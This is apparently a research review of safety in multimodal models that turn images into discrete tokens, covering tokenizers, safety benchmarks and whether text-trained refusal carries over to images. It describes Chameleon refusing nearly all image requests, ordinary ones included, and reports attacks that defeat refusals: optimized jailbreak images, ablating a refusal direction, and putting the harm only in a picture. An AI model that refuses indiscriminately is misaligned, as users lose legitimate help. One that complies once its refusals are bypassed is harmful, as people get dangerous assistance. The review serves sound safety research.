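# Safety risks when images and text share one discrete token stream

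## How images become tokens in the same sequence as text

A multimodal model is an AI system that works with more than one kind of data, most often text and images. Ordinary language models read text as tokens, which are short pieces of words that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Some multimodal models also turn images into tokens, put them in one sequence with the text tokens, and process that sequence with a single neural network. A model that does this is a shared-token model. Each image token represents part of the image and is an integer that identifies one entry in a fixed list of vectors (ordered lists of numbers).

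The design matters for safety because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and much of that training uses text. If images reach the network in the same form as words, the training may carry over to them, but it may not. The integers for a patch of flame and for the word "flame" come from the same list, but that doesn't force the network to connect them. Several quite different designs also have similar names, so a result about one may not hold for another.

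### From pixels to integers

An image tokenizer converts images into tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, compared seven tokenizers that all have the same three parts. The encoder, a neural network, turns the image into a grid of vectors, roughly one per region. The quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of vectors called the codebook. The decoder turns the chosen entries back into pixels, and in a multimodal model it serves as the de-tokenizer.

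Write z for one of the encoder's vectors and c₁, c₂, …, c_K for the K entries of the codebook. The image token is the index

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖²

which means: compute the squared distance from z to every code and keep the number of the closest one. Suppose the codebook has only two codes, number 1 at (0, 0) and number 2 at (1, 0), and the encoder produces the vector (0.48, 0.10). The squared distance to the first code is 0.48² + 0.10² = 0.2404. To the second it is 0.52² + 0.10² = 0.2804. The vector becomes token 1, and the values 0.48 and 0.10 go no further. A vector at (0.52, 0.10) would have become token 2, so a small change to a picture can flip a token. And since the choice jumps instead of sliding, it gives no usable gradient to someone who wants to adjust the picture step by step.

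The codebook comes out of training. Part of the training objective, for a vector z and its chosen code c, is

‖sg(z) − c‖² + β‖z − sg(c)‖²

where sg ("stop-gradient") tells the training procedure to treat that quantity as a constant and β sets the balance. The first term pulls each code toward the vectors that land on it. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the codes that exist. Alongside these terms the tokenizer learns to reconstruct images so that they match the originals in pixels and in appearance. Some tokenizers also learn to match captions, which pushes their codes toward meaning. Developers then usually freeze the tokenizer before they train the large model on top of it.

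Li and colleagues extended the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open text models from Alibaba, with one new entry for each integer code in the codebook, plus markers for the start and end of an image. A 256 × 256 picture became 256 image tokens. The transformer, the network that predicts the next token, looks up a learned vector called an embedding for each word or image token in one shared table. The model learns to produce images from descriptions when the text comes first in a training example, and to describe images when the image comes first. To generate an image, it emits image tokens one at a time and the de-tokenizer renders them. The transformer never receives pixels, so all its information about a user's picture has passed through the codebook.

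A shared token stream is attractive because one vocabulary, one sequence format and one training objective cover many combinations of input and output, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out, though errors accumulate when a model must write a long run of image tokens. The main drawback is that rounding images to discrete tokens loses detail. A model that keeps images as continuous vectors avoids the rounding, but it needs another method, such as diffusion (drawing a picture by removing noise in steps), to produce images.

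### Chameleon, Emu3 and Tar

Researchers have attacked the safety of Meta's Chameleon more directly than that of any other shared-token model. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, chose it because Chameleon models were then the only open-source models of this type. Its tokenizer encodes an image as 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each and quantizes each vector into a token, for which the transformer looks up an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Meta trained the model from scratch on mixed data instead of adding vision to a finished language model. Chameleon can in principle generate image tokens as well as process them, but image generation was unavailable when Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on their safety benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, so their Chameleon results cover only text replies.

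Emu3, an 8-billion-parameter model, is the clearest example. According to its report, *Emu3* (2024), the tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 image into 4,096 tokens, one for each 8 × 8 block of pixels, from a codebook of 32,768 entries. Each token carries 15 bits, so the whole image takes 61,440 bits, about a hundredth of the size of the raw pixels. The full vocabulary, including text, has 184,622 entries. A typical training example starts with a caption, followed by a marker, the resolution in plain text, another marker, and the image tokens, with tokens marking line breaks. The team halved the weight of image tokens in the training loss so that they would not outweigh the text.

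After this common stage, the developers tuned Emu3 separately for drawing and for answering questions about images. The tuning for drawing included direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor outputs people chose over outputs they rejected. AI companies also use this method for safety, but Emu3's voters judged visual appeal and how well the image matched the prompt. The report's training sections describe no safety training. Emu3 also had no earlier refusal training to lose, because the team borrowed the architecture of Llama 2 but trained the weights from scratch. Peng and colleagues list the model's backbone, the language model underneath it, as "Llama-8B", which could suggest that it inherited something from Meta's Llama, but the Emu3 report is the better authority on this.

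Tar took the other route. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a text model already tuned to follow instructions, and retrained all of its weights on images and text. Their codebook is the unusual part. They picked 65,536 tokens from Qwen2.5's text vocabulary, froze the embeddings of those tokens as a matrix E, and learned a single matrix W so that the codebook is

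C = EW

So every image code is a transformed copy of the embedding of a real piece of text. Of these models, Tar comes closest to treating images as words. It turns a 384 × 384 picture into 729, 169 or 81 tokens, depending on how much detail the task needs. The tokens capture content but drop fine texture, so a separate generative model, called a de-tokenizer, must restore it. Tar has two de-tokenizers. One generates a second, finer set of image tokens, and the other uses diffusion.

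The training recipe for Tar lists no safety data, but the model starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Peng and colleagues label as safety-aligned. Tar could therefore keep or lose that model's safety behavior, which makes it useful for studying how image training affects text refusals.

### LongCat-Next and residual codes

A single code describes an image region only coarsely, so newer tokenizers use several codes for each region. In March 2026, *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) presented a model that does this. The model, from the Chinese technology company Meituan, has 68.5 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

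Its tokenizer uses residual quantization. It finds the nearest code, subtracts that code from the vector, and quantizes the remainder with a second codebook, then repeats. With r₀ as the encoder's vector (after a learned projection), each level l does two things:

qₗ = the code nearest to rₗ₋₁, and rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − qₗ

The sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q₈ is the final approximation. In the toy example, the first code was (0, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.48, 0.10). If a second codebook held (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the quantizer would choose (0.5, 0), and the error would shrink from about 0.49 to about 0.10. LongCat-Next has eight levels with 16,384 codes each, or 131,072 codes in total. Choosing one code from each level allows 2¹¹², or roughly 5 × 10³³, combinations for a single image position.

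Treating each position's eight integer codes as separate items would make the sequence eight times longer, so the model adds their embeddings and the transformer processes the sum as one item. To generate an image, a small extra network produces all eight codes for a position within one step of the main model. A pixel decoder then recovers the layout, and a refiner sharpens the texture. Audio uses the same scheme, with a tokenizer that produces 12.5 positions per second and eight codes for each, from codebooks that shrink from about 8,000 entries to about 1,000.

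Discretization was long thought to make models worse at interpreting images. To test this, the developers trained a discrete version and a continuous version side by side in a smaller setup with a 7-billion-parameter language model. With little data, the discrete version scored 598 on a test of reading text in images, against 779 for the continuous one. With far more data, the scores were 844 and 858, and the discrete version led by 60 to 58 on a test of university-level questions. The shared-token design can therefore be competitive on these tests, which makes its safety properties worth knowing.

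The LongCat report contains almost nothing about these risks. It details the main model's four training stages and describes filters for resolution, watermarks and machine-made images. Its reinforcement learning for image generation rewards correct objects and colors, legible text, a match with the prompt, and image quality. None of this is safety training, and the dozens of benchmark results include no refusal test or safety score, though Meituan may have done such work without publishing it. In one plot, the model's image and text embeddings intermingle, while those of Qwen2.5-VL, a more conventional model, form separate clusters. This is weak evidence that refusals would carry over from text to images, because a two-dimensional plot of embeddings reveals little about behavior.

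### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

Safety training is the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse, or decline, harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses or by rewarding such responses. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. By this definition, Emu3 answering a dangerous question is not evidence of a jailbreak, because as far as its report shows, nobody trained it to refuse.

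Chameleon meets the condition. Rando and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version, without any attack, on 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. It refused 77.5% of them and gave an unsafe answer to 2.5%. At least a fifth of the replies were neither, so a reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful output. Researchers use other AI models to judge the outputs, but they define "attack" differently. For Rando and colleagues, an attack is an image or text they optimized to defeat the model. In *UniSAFE*, a benchmark of 6,802 test cases, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) report the success rate of harmful requests that no one has optimized against a particular model. Many of these requests combine a harmless-looking image with a harmless-looking instruction. They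 average three judge models' verdicts and warn that a low rate can simply mean a model failed to follow the instruction. For example, a model that cannot draw a recognizable weapon would have a low rate on requests to draw one.

Uni-SafeBench summarizes safety with its Both-Safe rate, the share of responses that the judge considers safe both on their own and in light of the request. Refusals count toward this rate, as do other harmless replies, so a model can score well without being useful. Uni-SafeBench therefore scores usefulness separately.

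### Four designs under similar names

The terms "token" and "early fusion" cause much of the confusion in this field. Rando and colleagues use "early fusion" for models that convert every kind of input into discrete tokens. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model designs, uses it for any model that maps all data into one shared embedding space from the outset. Its examples include Chameleon but also Transfusion, which has no discrete image tokens. A model labeled "early fusion" therefore may or may not use a codebook to convert images into discrete tokens.

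Shared-token models such as Chameleon, Emu3, Tar and LongCat-Next pass input images through that codebook. Adapter-based models instead add a separate vision encoder to a language model and train a small connecting network to map the encoder's continuous vectors into the space of the word embeddings. The early model LLaVA needed only about 600,000 image–text pairs for this step. Every stage from pixel to output in an adapter-based model is smooth, so an attacker who has the weights can follow gradients back to the image.

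Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4 are harder to classify. An and colleagues describe Llama 4 as projecting images into continuous embeddings that the transformer processes jointly with text from its first layers, and Gemma 4 as interleaving "continuous soft tokens" with text. Images and text share a sequence in both models, but a soft token is a vector that can take any value, not an entry from a fixed codebook. The models also cannot output soft tokens, since both families produce only text.

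The last group consists of unified models, which both understand and generate images, that either process images differently for the two tasks or rely on diffusion. Janus-Pro uses one encoder to turn input images into continuous features and another to represent the images it generates as discrete tokens, so surveys classify it in conflicting ways. Li and colleagues group it with Chameleon as purely autoregressive, meaning that it generates one token after another, and An and colleagues mark it as discrete. Lee and colleagues cite its predecessor, Janus, under two different headings. Under an attack through an input image, Janus-Pro behaves like an adapter-based model, because such an attack depends on how the model reads images. Bagel and Show-o2 combine next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images, and neither uses discrete image tokens.

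In the table below, "labeled" means that Peng and colleagues mark the model as safety-aligned.

| Design | Model | Image input | Image output | Known safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-token | Chameleon | 1,024 discrete tokens | Discrete tokens by design; unavailable in Uni-SafeBench | Labeled; refuses most harmful text requests |
| Shared-token | Emu3 | 4,096 discrete tokens for 512 × 512 pixels | Discrete tokens | Not labeled; none in its training description |
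| Shared-token | Tar | 81 to 729 discrete tokens | Discrete tokens, then a generative de-tokenizer | Not labeled; none in its recipe, but its starting model is labeled |
| Shared-token | LongCat-Next | Eight discrete codes per position | Eight discrete codes per position, then decoder and refiner | None in its report |
| Adapter-based | DeepSeek-VL-Chat | Continuous vectors | None | Labeled |
| Early fusion, continuous input | Llama 4, Gemma 4 | Continuous vectors | None | Not among the models in Uni-SafeBench |
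| Unified, separate encoders | Janus-Pro | Continuous vectors | Discrete tokens | Not labeled; starts from a base model without chat tuning |
| Unified, diffusion output | Bagel, Show-o2 | Continuous vectors | Diffusion | Not labeled; the starting model of both is labeled |

A missing label is weaker evidence than a label. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 also have no label, yet they explicitly refused 59% and 47% of the harmful requests in the same benchmark. For Emu3 and Tar, the missing label is consistent with what their developers wrote about training.

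### What companies disclose

Outsiders can't fill in that table with much confidence for the large companies' products. Google's Gemini team wrote in 2023 that its models could output images through discrete image tokens, and OpenAI described GPT-4o in 2024 as one network trained end to end on text, images and sound. Based on such statements, Rando and colleagues cite both companies' work as examples of early fusion. Neither statement included a tokenizer, a codebook size or an account of how images enter the model, and the designs may have changed since. An and colleagues compare only open models and reports with a verified architecture, and they include no GPT or Gemini model. Peng and colleagues leave the backbone column blank for both.

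A second obstacle is that commercial products wrap their models in filters. A blocked request can therefore be a model-level refusal, in which the model declines in words, or a system-level refusal, in which a filter stops the request or the output. Lee and colleagues separate the two for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which helps show which safeguard blocked a request. This doesn't establish whether the model read the image as discrete tokens, so a good safety score for either product is not evidence about the shared-token design.

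## Whether refusal learned from text carries over to images

There is a simple argument that a shared-token model shouldn't need separate safety training for pictures:

1. Image tokens and text tokens pass through the same layers.
2. Training gives the same content similar internal representations, whether it arrives as a picture or as words.
3. Refusal responds to that content and not to its form.

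If all these claims hold, a model that refuses a written request about making a bomb should also refuse when the text says "this" and a picture shows the bomb. The claim about layers is true by design, but the claims about representations and refusal are empirical, and researchers have tested them mostly on different models.

### Shared layers, separate representations

Adapter-based models also process images and text in shared layers, since their image vectors and text go through the same transformer. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed that this doesn't guarantee that safety behavior learned from text carries over to images. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, gore and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. Then they asked three adapter-based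 models, whose safety behavior came mostly from the text models underneath, to describe either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. For LLaVA-1.6 the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%. The absolute levels mean little, because describing a photograph of a gun isn't obviously harmful and a small model judged the responses, but the gap between pictures and captions is hard to dismiss.

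To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer j into a probability distribution Pⱼ over possible next words. They then computed how much each word x had gained since the previous layer:

Dⱼ(x) = log [Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x)]

According to them, refusal starts at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. Attention to the harmful words in the text peaks around the same layers. At those layers, the model's internal states for a picture differ from its states for the picture's caption, which would explain why the picture doesn't trigger a refusal. When they changed the training so that related text guided the image vectors toward the vectors for the matching text, refusal did carry over, without any safety examples that contained images. This supports a conditional version of the argument, that refusal can transfer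 if the representations really are similar.

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that two shared-token models, Chameleon and Emu3, met that condition less well than LLaVA-OneVision, an adapter-based model, even though shared-token models can learn pictures and words together from the start. Using 10,000 captioned photographs, they measured the cosine similarity between image and text vectors at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 in every layer, at both 7 and 34 billion parameters. In Emu3, which they had tuned further so that one version could both draw and describe, the median started around 0.2 and fell to 0. In LLaVA-OneVision, it also started around 0.2 but rose to 0.5.

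Discrete tokens probably don't cause the separation between image and text vectors in Chameleon. VILA-U also quantizes its images, yet its image and text vectors mix in the late layers, much as LLaVA's do. It builds on the language model Llama 2, and its tokenizer uses features that already match pictures with captions. Serra and colleagues suggest that the separation comes from training from scratch, having to generate both images and text, and using a tokenizer that records local appearance instead of meaning. By that reasoning, Tar should resemble VILA-U more than Chameleon because it starts from Qwen2.5 and derives its codebook from word embeddings, but Serra and colleagues did not test Tar.

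In Chameleon, information about an image reaches the text largely through one position, the marker that ends the image. When Serra and colleagues stopped the text from attending to that marker, Chameleon-7B's score on a question-answering test fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and its captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04. Blocking all the image tokens but leaving the marker lowered the scores less, to 0.40 and 0.27. Replacing the marker's internal state with one taken from a picture of a different animal changed which animal the model favored in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and about 75% for Emu3. If Chameleon refuses because of what a picture shows, the refusal probably depends on information passed through this marker. However, the experiments used animals and everyday scenes, not harmful content.

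So the plain claim that images and text have similar representations is false for these two models. A weaker version could still be true. Harmful items might differ from harmless ones in the same direction for both images and text, even if image vectors lie far from text vectors. Cosine similarity between the two groups would not show this shared direction.

### The same harm as a picture and as writing

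Testing whether refusal responds to content or form requires keeping the content fixed while changing the form. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with ten models from the Qwen, InternVL, Gemma and GLM families. All ten read images as continuous vectors, including the four that the paper calls "natively multimodal". The test combined 472 harmful intentions with eight image conditions and three kinds of question. When the harmful requests were in plain text, the models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of them.

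The most useful question was a neutral one that asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed. The harmful intention was then present only in the image, either as a picture or as written words. Averaged over the ten models, refusal was about 65% for the pictures and 88% for the words. The difference varied a lot:

| Model | Refused, harmful picture | Refused, harmful words in an image |
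|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |

The written and pictured versions both entered through the same vision encoder, so the input route can't explain the gap. Refusal depends partly on form, and writing triggers it more reliably than pictures do, even when the writing is inside an image. Some of the gap may come from perception, because a picture can be less clear than a written phrase about which activity is meant.

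When a harmful picture accompanied an unrelated, harmless question, nine of the ten models in the study refused less than 26% of the time. Models should answer harmless questions, so these low rates aren't a safety failure, and Li, Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as excessive.

They also searched for the individual neurons behind refusal. For each candidate, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average over harmless queries and checked whether the model became less likely to open with a refusal. They then silenced the neurons they had found and searched again for others that had compensated for the loss. The text-based search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total. Silencing them lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful pictures with the neutral question by about 20 points. This is good evidence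 of partial transfer, since neurons identified from text alone also contribute to refusing pictures.

A matching search that started from images found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model spreads visual safety over many components. They also analyzed directions in the activations and found that five sufficed for text, while fifty were needed for images. This second analysis is weaker because in Qwen2.5-VL, the model they report in detail, removing the five text directions lowered refusal by only five points, which left little effect to localize.

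### Uni-SafeBench's image-input results

None of those ten models uses image tokens. Uni-SafeBench covers several that do, which makes it the main source of behavioral evidence on the design. Its 2,939 harmful requests fall into seven tasks. Three ask the model to write text, draw an image or edit one. The other four ask a question about an image, and they differ in where the harm lies:

- in both the image and the text (455 requests)
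- only in the image (467)
- only in the text (454)
- only in the combination of a harmless-looking image and a harmless-looking text (314)

An AI judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, first summarizes the harmful intention behind a request. To assess contextual safety, it uses that intention to classify the response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. To assess intrinsic safety, it considers the response alone. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect a wire passes the intrinsic test, but it fails the contextual one if the picture shows high-voltage equipment. A response counts toward the Both-Safe rate only if it passes both tests.

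The judge agreed with human annotators on about 94% of cases for each judgment. A much larger judge from the same family classified 31.2% of responses overall as contextually unsafe, up from 23.3%. The published safety scores may therefore somewhat overstate safety.

The table gives Peng and colleagues' results for two of the question tasks. "Labeled" again means that they mark a model as safety-aligned.

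| Model | Image input | Safety background | Both-Safe, harm only in image | Both-Safe, harm only in text | Explicit refusals, harm only in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Discrete tokens | Labeled | 0.989 | 0.996 | 94.4% |
| Emu3 | Discrete tokens | None known | 0.221 | 0.249 | 1.1% |
| Tar-7B | Discrete tokens | Starting model labeled | 0.679 | 0.756 | 32.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Discrete tokens | Starting model safety-aligned | 0.439 | 0.509 | 16.5% |
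| JanusFlow | Continuous vectors | Starts from a base model | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.2% |
| Janus-Pro | Continuous vectors | Starts from a base model | 0.323 | 0.460 | 4.5% |
| Harmon | Continuous vectors | Starting model safety-aligned | 0.602 | 0.460 | 26.1% |
| Show-o2 | Continuous vectors | Starting model labeled | 0.604 | 0.568 | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | Continuous vectors | Labeled | 0.833 | 0.667 | 49.0% |
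| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | Continuous vectors | Labeled | 0.897 | 0.958 | 9.4% |

Peng and colleagues interpret their results as a bias toward text, meaning that a model's remaining safety training responds to harmful words but mostly not to harmful images. They cite JanusFlow, a relative of Janus-Pro. Its Both-Safe rate is 0.505 when the text and image are both harmful and 0.193 when only the image is.

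This evidence is weaker than it looks. JanusFlow was built from a base model without chat tuning, so it may have had little safety training to draw on. Its explicit refusals rise only from 0.2% to 7.3% between the two conditions, which accounts for about seven of the 31 points of difference. It also scores 0.328 when the text alone is harmful. If harmful words protected it, adding a harmful picture shouldn't raise the score to 0.505. Emu3 shows almost the same gap as JanusFlow, 0.538 against 0.221, but leftover safety training can hardly be the cause, because Emu3 has no known safety training and refuses 2% of requests or fewer in both conditions.

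A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ in more than where the harm appears. Peng and colleagues built each task from a different existing collection, so the requests aren't matched pairs. The task with harm only in the image is also unusual because its questions are harmless in themselves, but a model can fail by describing what it sees. The intrinsic judgment marks a graphic description as unsafe even if the user had an innocent reason to ask.

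In the table, Tar, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow and Qwen2.5-VL do worse with harmful images than with harmful text. Show-o2 does slightly better with images (0.604 against 0.568), and Harmon and DeepSeek-VL-Chat do clearly better. These last three results weaken the case for a general bias toward text, but the image and text requests weren't matched, so it's unclear whether the models or the questions explain the exceptions.

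The last column is more informative about transfer. Peng and colleagues note that current unified models generally receive no further safety training after learning to handle images. Refusals of harmful pictures should then be rare in models that never had text safety training and more common in models that started with it. The results roughly match this prediction. Emu3, JanusFlow and Janus-Pro refused between 0% and 5%, while Tar, Harmon and Show-o2, which started from versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, refused between 16% and 35%. Bagel fits less well, refusing about 9% despite having the same starting model as Show-o2. The comparison is also uncontrolled, since it covers only a handful of models that differ in size and training data.

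Tar-7B comes closest to a real test of the argument, because it combines discrete image tokens with a safety-aligned starting model. It explicitly refused 32.5% of requests with a harmful image and 42.5% of those with harmful text, so some refusal seems to carry over to image tokens. It is unclear how much refusal was lost in going from text to images, because Tar had already lost part of its starting model's refusal on plain text.

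### Why Emu3 and Chameleon can't settle it

The two best-known shared-token models in the benchmark are the least useful for this question. One of them, Emu3, scores low on both harmful images and harmful text. It has no known safety training and therefore no refusal behavior to transfer, so its compliance with a harmful image is not evidence that refusal learned from text fails to carry over.

Chameleon's Both-Safe rate is about 0.99 on all four question tasks, but it achieves this by explicitly refusing between 93% and 99.1% of the requests in each task. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and a separate usefulness test suggests that Chameleon is close to doing so. It scored 0.245 on MMBench, a set of ordinary questions about images, which was the lowest score of any model tested. Tar-7B scored 0.709.

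Poor image understanding alone doesn't explain that score, because Serra and colleagues got reasonable answers from Chameleon-7B on a different set of image questions. The model also scored 0.508 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in plain text, close to DeepSeek-VL-Chat's 0.521, so it isn't generally useless. It also refuses more often when a picture is involved. On harmful requests in text alone, Peng and colleagues recorded explicit refusals in only 45.6% of cases. The simplest reading is that an image makes Chameleon much more likely to refuse, regardless of what the image shows.

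A milder form of this effect appears in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with continuous image inputs. In an experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, it refused 85.6% of harmful requests without an image and 95.6% with a blank one. Because a blank image adds no harmful content, a model that refuses more often after a picture is added hasn't necessarily understood any danger in the picture. To show that it can tell the difference, Chameleon would have to answer a question when the picture is harmless and refuse the same question when the picture is harmful.

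### Moving a refusal direction from text to images

Behavior can hide a signal that the model computes but doesn't act on. To look for one, researchers use refusal directions. They run a model on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless ones that it answers, and record the internal activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last position of the input. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

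d = μ_refused − μ_accepted

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector d̂. For a new input with activation h, the projection ⟨h, d̂⟩ measures how far the input lies along that direction. Adding d̂ to the activation makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely.

Rando and colleagues found such a direction in Chameleon-7B, a shared-token model. They computed it from 20 text prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. Refusals of harmful text requests fell from 77.5% to 2.5%, and unsafe answers rose to 81.3%. They did not examine whether harmful images also activate the direction.

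D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tackled that question in June 2026 on models with continuous image inputs. They computed directions from text alone and then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images while they amplified each activation along the direction:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d̂⟩d̂

Here α sets the strength. In most layers of the three models in this first trial (Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5), the change made the models more likely to refuse unsafe images than safe ones. A direction derived only from text therefore carried some information about images. The change also had a serious flaw, because at one layer of Gemma 3 the model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

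The cause was a general offset that shifted image inputs of every kind toward the refusal side, whether or not their content was harmful. As an invented example, suppose harmless text has an average projection of 0 and harmful text an average of 2. A harmless picture might then have a projection of 1.5 and a harmful one 1.7. The harmful picture is correctly placed closer to refusal than the harmless one, but both are far toward the refusal side simply because they are pictures.

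D'Incà and colleagues corrected this by centering the activations. They fed the model randomly colored images with no meaningful content, averaged the resulting activations into μ_neutral, and subtracted that average from every image activation. If the colored images averaged 1.6 in the invented example, the harmless picture would move to −0.1 and the harmful one to +0.1. The full method then pushes an input toward refusal only if its centered projection is positive:

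s = max(0, ⟨h − μ_neutral, d̂⟩) d̂

It scales the push by the distance to the nearer of the two text averages and chooses the layer without using any harmful images.

On a collection of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, the results were as follows.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, after | Safe images refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
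| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Without centering, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and 97.1% of the unsafe ones. Chameleon also refused nearly everything. The correction lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of university-level questions from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models kept their accuracy.

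These results separate two things that the original argument runs together. The models' activations contain a distinction between harmful and harmless pictures that lines up with refusal of text. Left alone, the models seldom act on it when they write a caption. (Refusing to caption a disturbing photograph isn't always desirable either, so the "before" column partly reflects a reasonable choice by developers.)

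D'Incà and colleagues also tested harmful requests from HADES, on which Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 62.0% to 98.3%. HADES images contain embedded written cues. Uni-SafeBench's requests with harm only in the image also come from HADES, and if those images kept their text, some of the benchmark's "image" results measure refusal of words that the model read in a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models refuse harmful words in an image more readily than harmful pictures.

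### Cross-modal safety drift

Many dangerous requests contain no harmful words. A user might ask how to swap parts of "this mechanical item" and attach a photograph of a gun. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) named the loss of safety when the text is benign and only the image reveals the harm "cross-modal safety drift". In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as continuous vectors, responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful cue was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image.

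In the September 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues also examined how the failures happen by reading 200 of the model's unsafe responses. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the risk in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky element, sometimes even naming the firearm, and helped anyway. Better vision would do little to prevent this larger group of failures, because the model had already picked up the risky content.

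They then compared pairs of requests with the same unsafe image and the same intention, one with explicit harmful wording and one without. Inside Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the two versions were close together in meaning but far apart along the refusal axis. This is a cleaner test than Uni-SafeBench because the image and intention stay fixed, and the result is direct evidence against the claim that refusal responds only to content.

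Attention may partly explain this. In the layers tied to refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention that went to text, while harmful parts of an image received 3.0% of the attention that went to the image. The two percentages have different bases, though, and an image can take up hundreds of positions, so any one part of it would tend to get a small share even if the model were working properly.

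Signals from text could restore much of the lost refusal. Xiao and colleagues took the model's average activation for harmful text it had refused and subtracted its average activation for risky image requests it had answered. Adding this difference in most layers increased refusal of risky and harmless requests alike. But just before the refusal layers (around layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 15 in Gemma 3), it affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. They took a direction from there and refined it with a small amount of training, leaving the model itself unchanged.

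With the refined direction, Qwen3-VL's rate of unsafe responses fell from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a test in which the image and text each look harmless on their own. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the gain didn't come only from more refusals. On VLSBench, which pairs benign text with unsafe images, unsafe responses fell from 34.1% to 1.5%, but the training had used 300 examples from that benchmark, so SIUO is the better guide. Unlike D'Incà and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues needed risky images to build their direction, so their result concerns repairing transfer with a few hundred examples and doesn't show that text alone is enough.

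### From continuous vectors to image tokens

Both of these studies used models that turn an image into continuous vectors. Some of their findings should also hold for image tokens, because after the embedding lookup the layers process an image token like any other vector. Refusal directions are also usually read at the end of the prompt, where the text positions already contain the relevant information from the image, so whether the image came through a codebook matters less there. Chameleon has a usable refusal direction for text, and a defense that Rando and colleagues trained only on text attacks also held against their adversarial images in that model.

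The size of the effect is much harder to extrapolate to Chameleon and Emu3. Their image and text vectors are further apart than LLaVA's, so the offset that made centering necessary could be larger or point in a direction unrelated to refusal. In Chameleon, most of an image's meaning also reaches the text through the end-of-image marker, and a marker that carries enough information for a caption may not convey what makes a scene dangerous. Quantization can lose detail before the language model processes the image. The colored images might also need replacing, because a plain patch of color may use only a few codebook entries and give a poor average for pictures in general.

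A small experiment would settle much of this question. It would compute a refusal direction from text in a shared-token model, center the image activations, and measure whether harmful and harmless pictures separate along that direction. Tar-7B is a better candidate than Emu3 or Chameleon because it still refuses some harmful text and some harmful pictures, and it answers most ordinary questions about images.

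## Whether learning to handle images weakens refusal on text

Tar-7B gives harmful answers to text-only prompts much more often than the model it started from. Other unified models show the same pattern, which suggests that safety-trained language models generally refuse fewer harmful text-only requests after further training to read and draw images. Poor vision can't explain the change, because these requests contain no images. The claim covers only models that began with safety training, so it excludes Emu3 and JanusFlow.

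### Different losses from the same starting model

Peng and colleagues compared several models on the 630 text-only requests in Uni-SafeBench. They list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model for Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version for Tar-1.5B and Harmon.

| Model | How it handles images | Unsafe replies to text | Both-Safe rate on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Text only | 1.9% | 0.981 |
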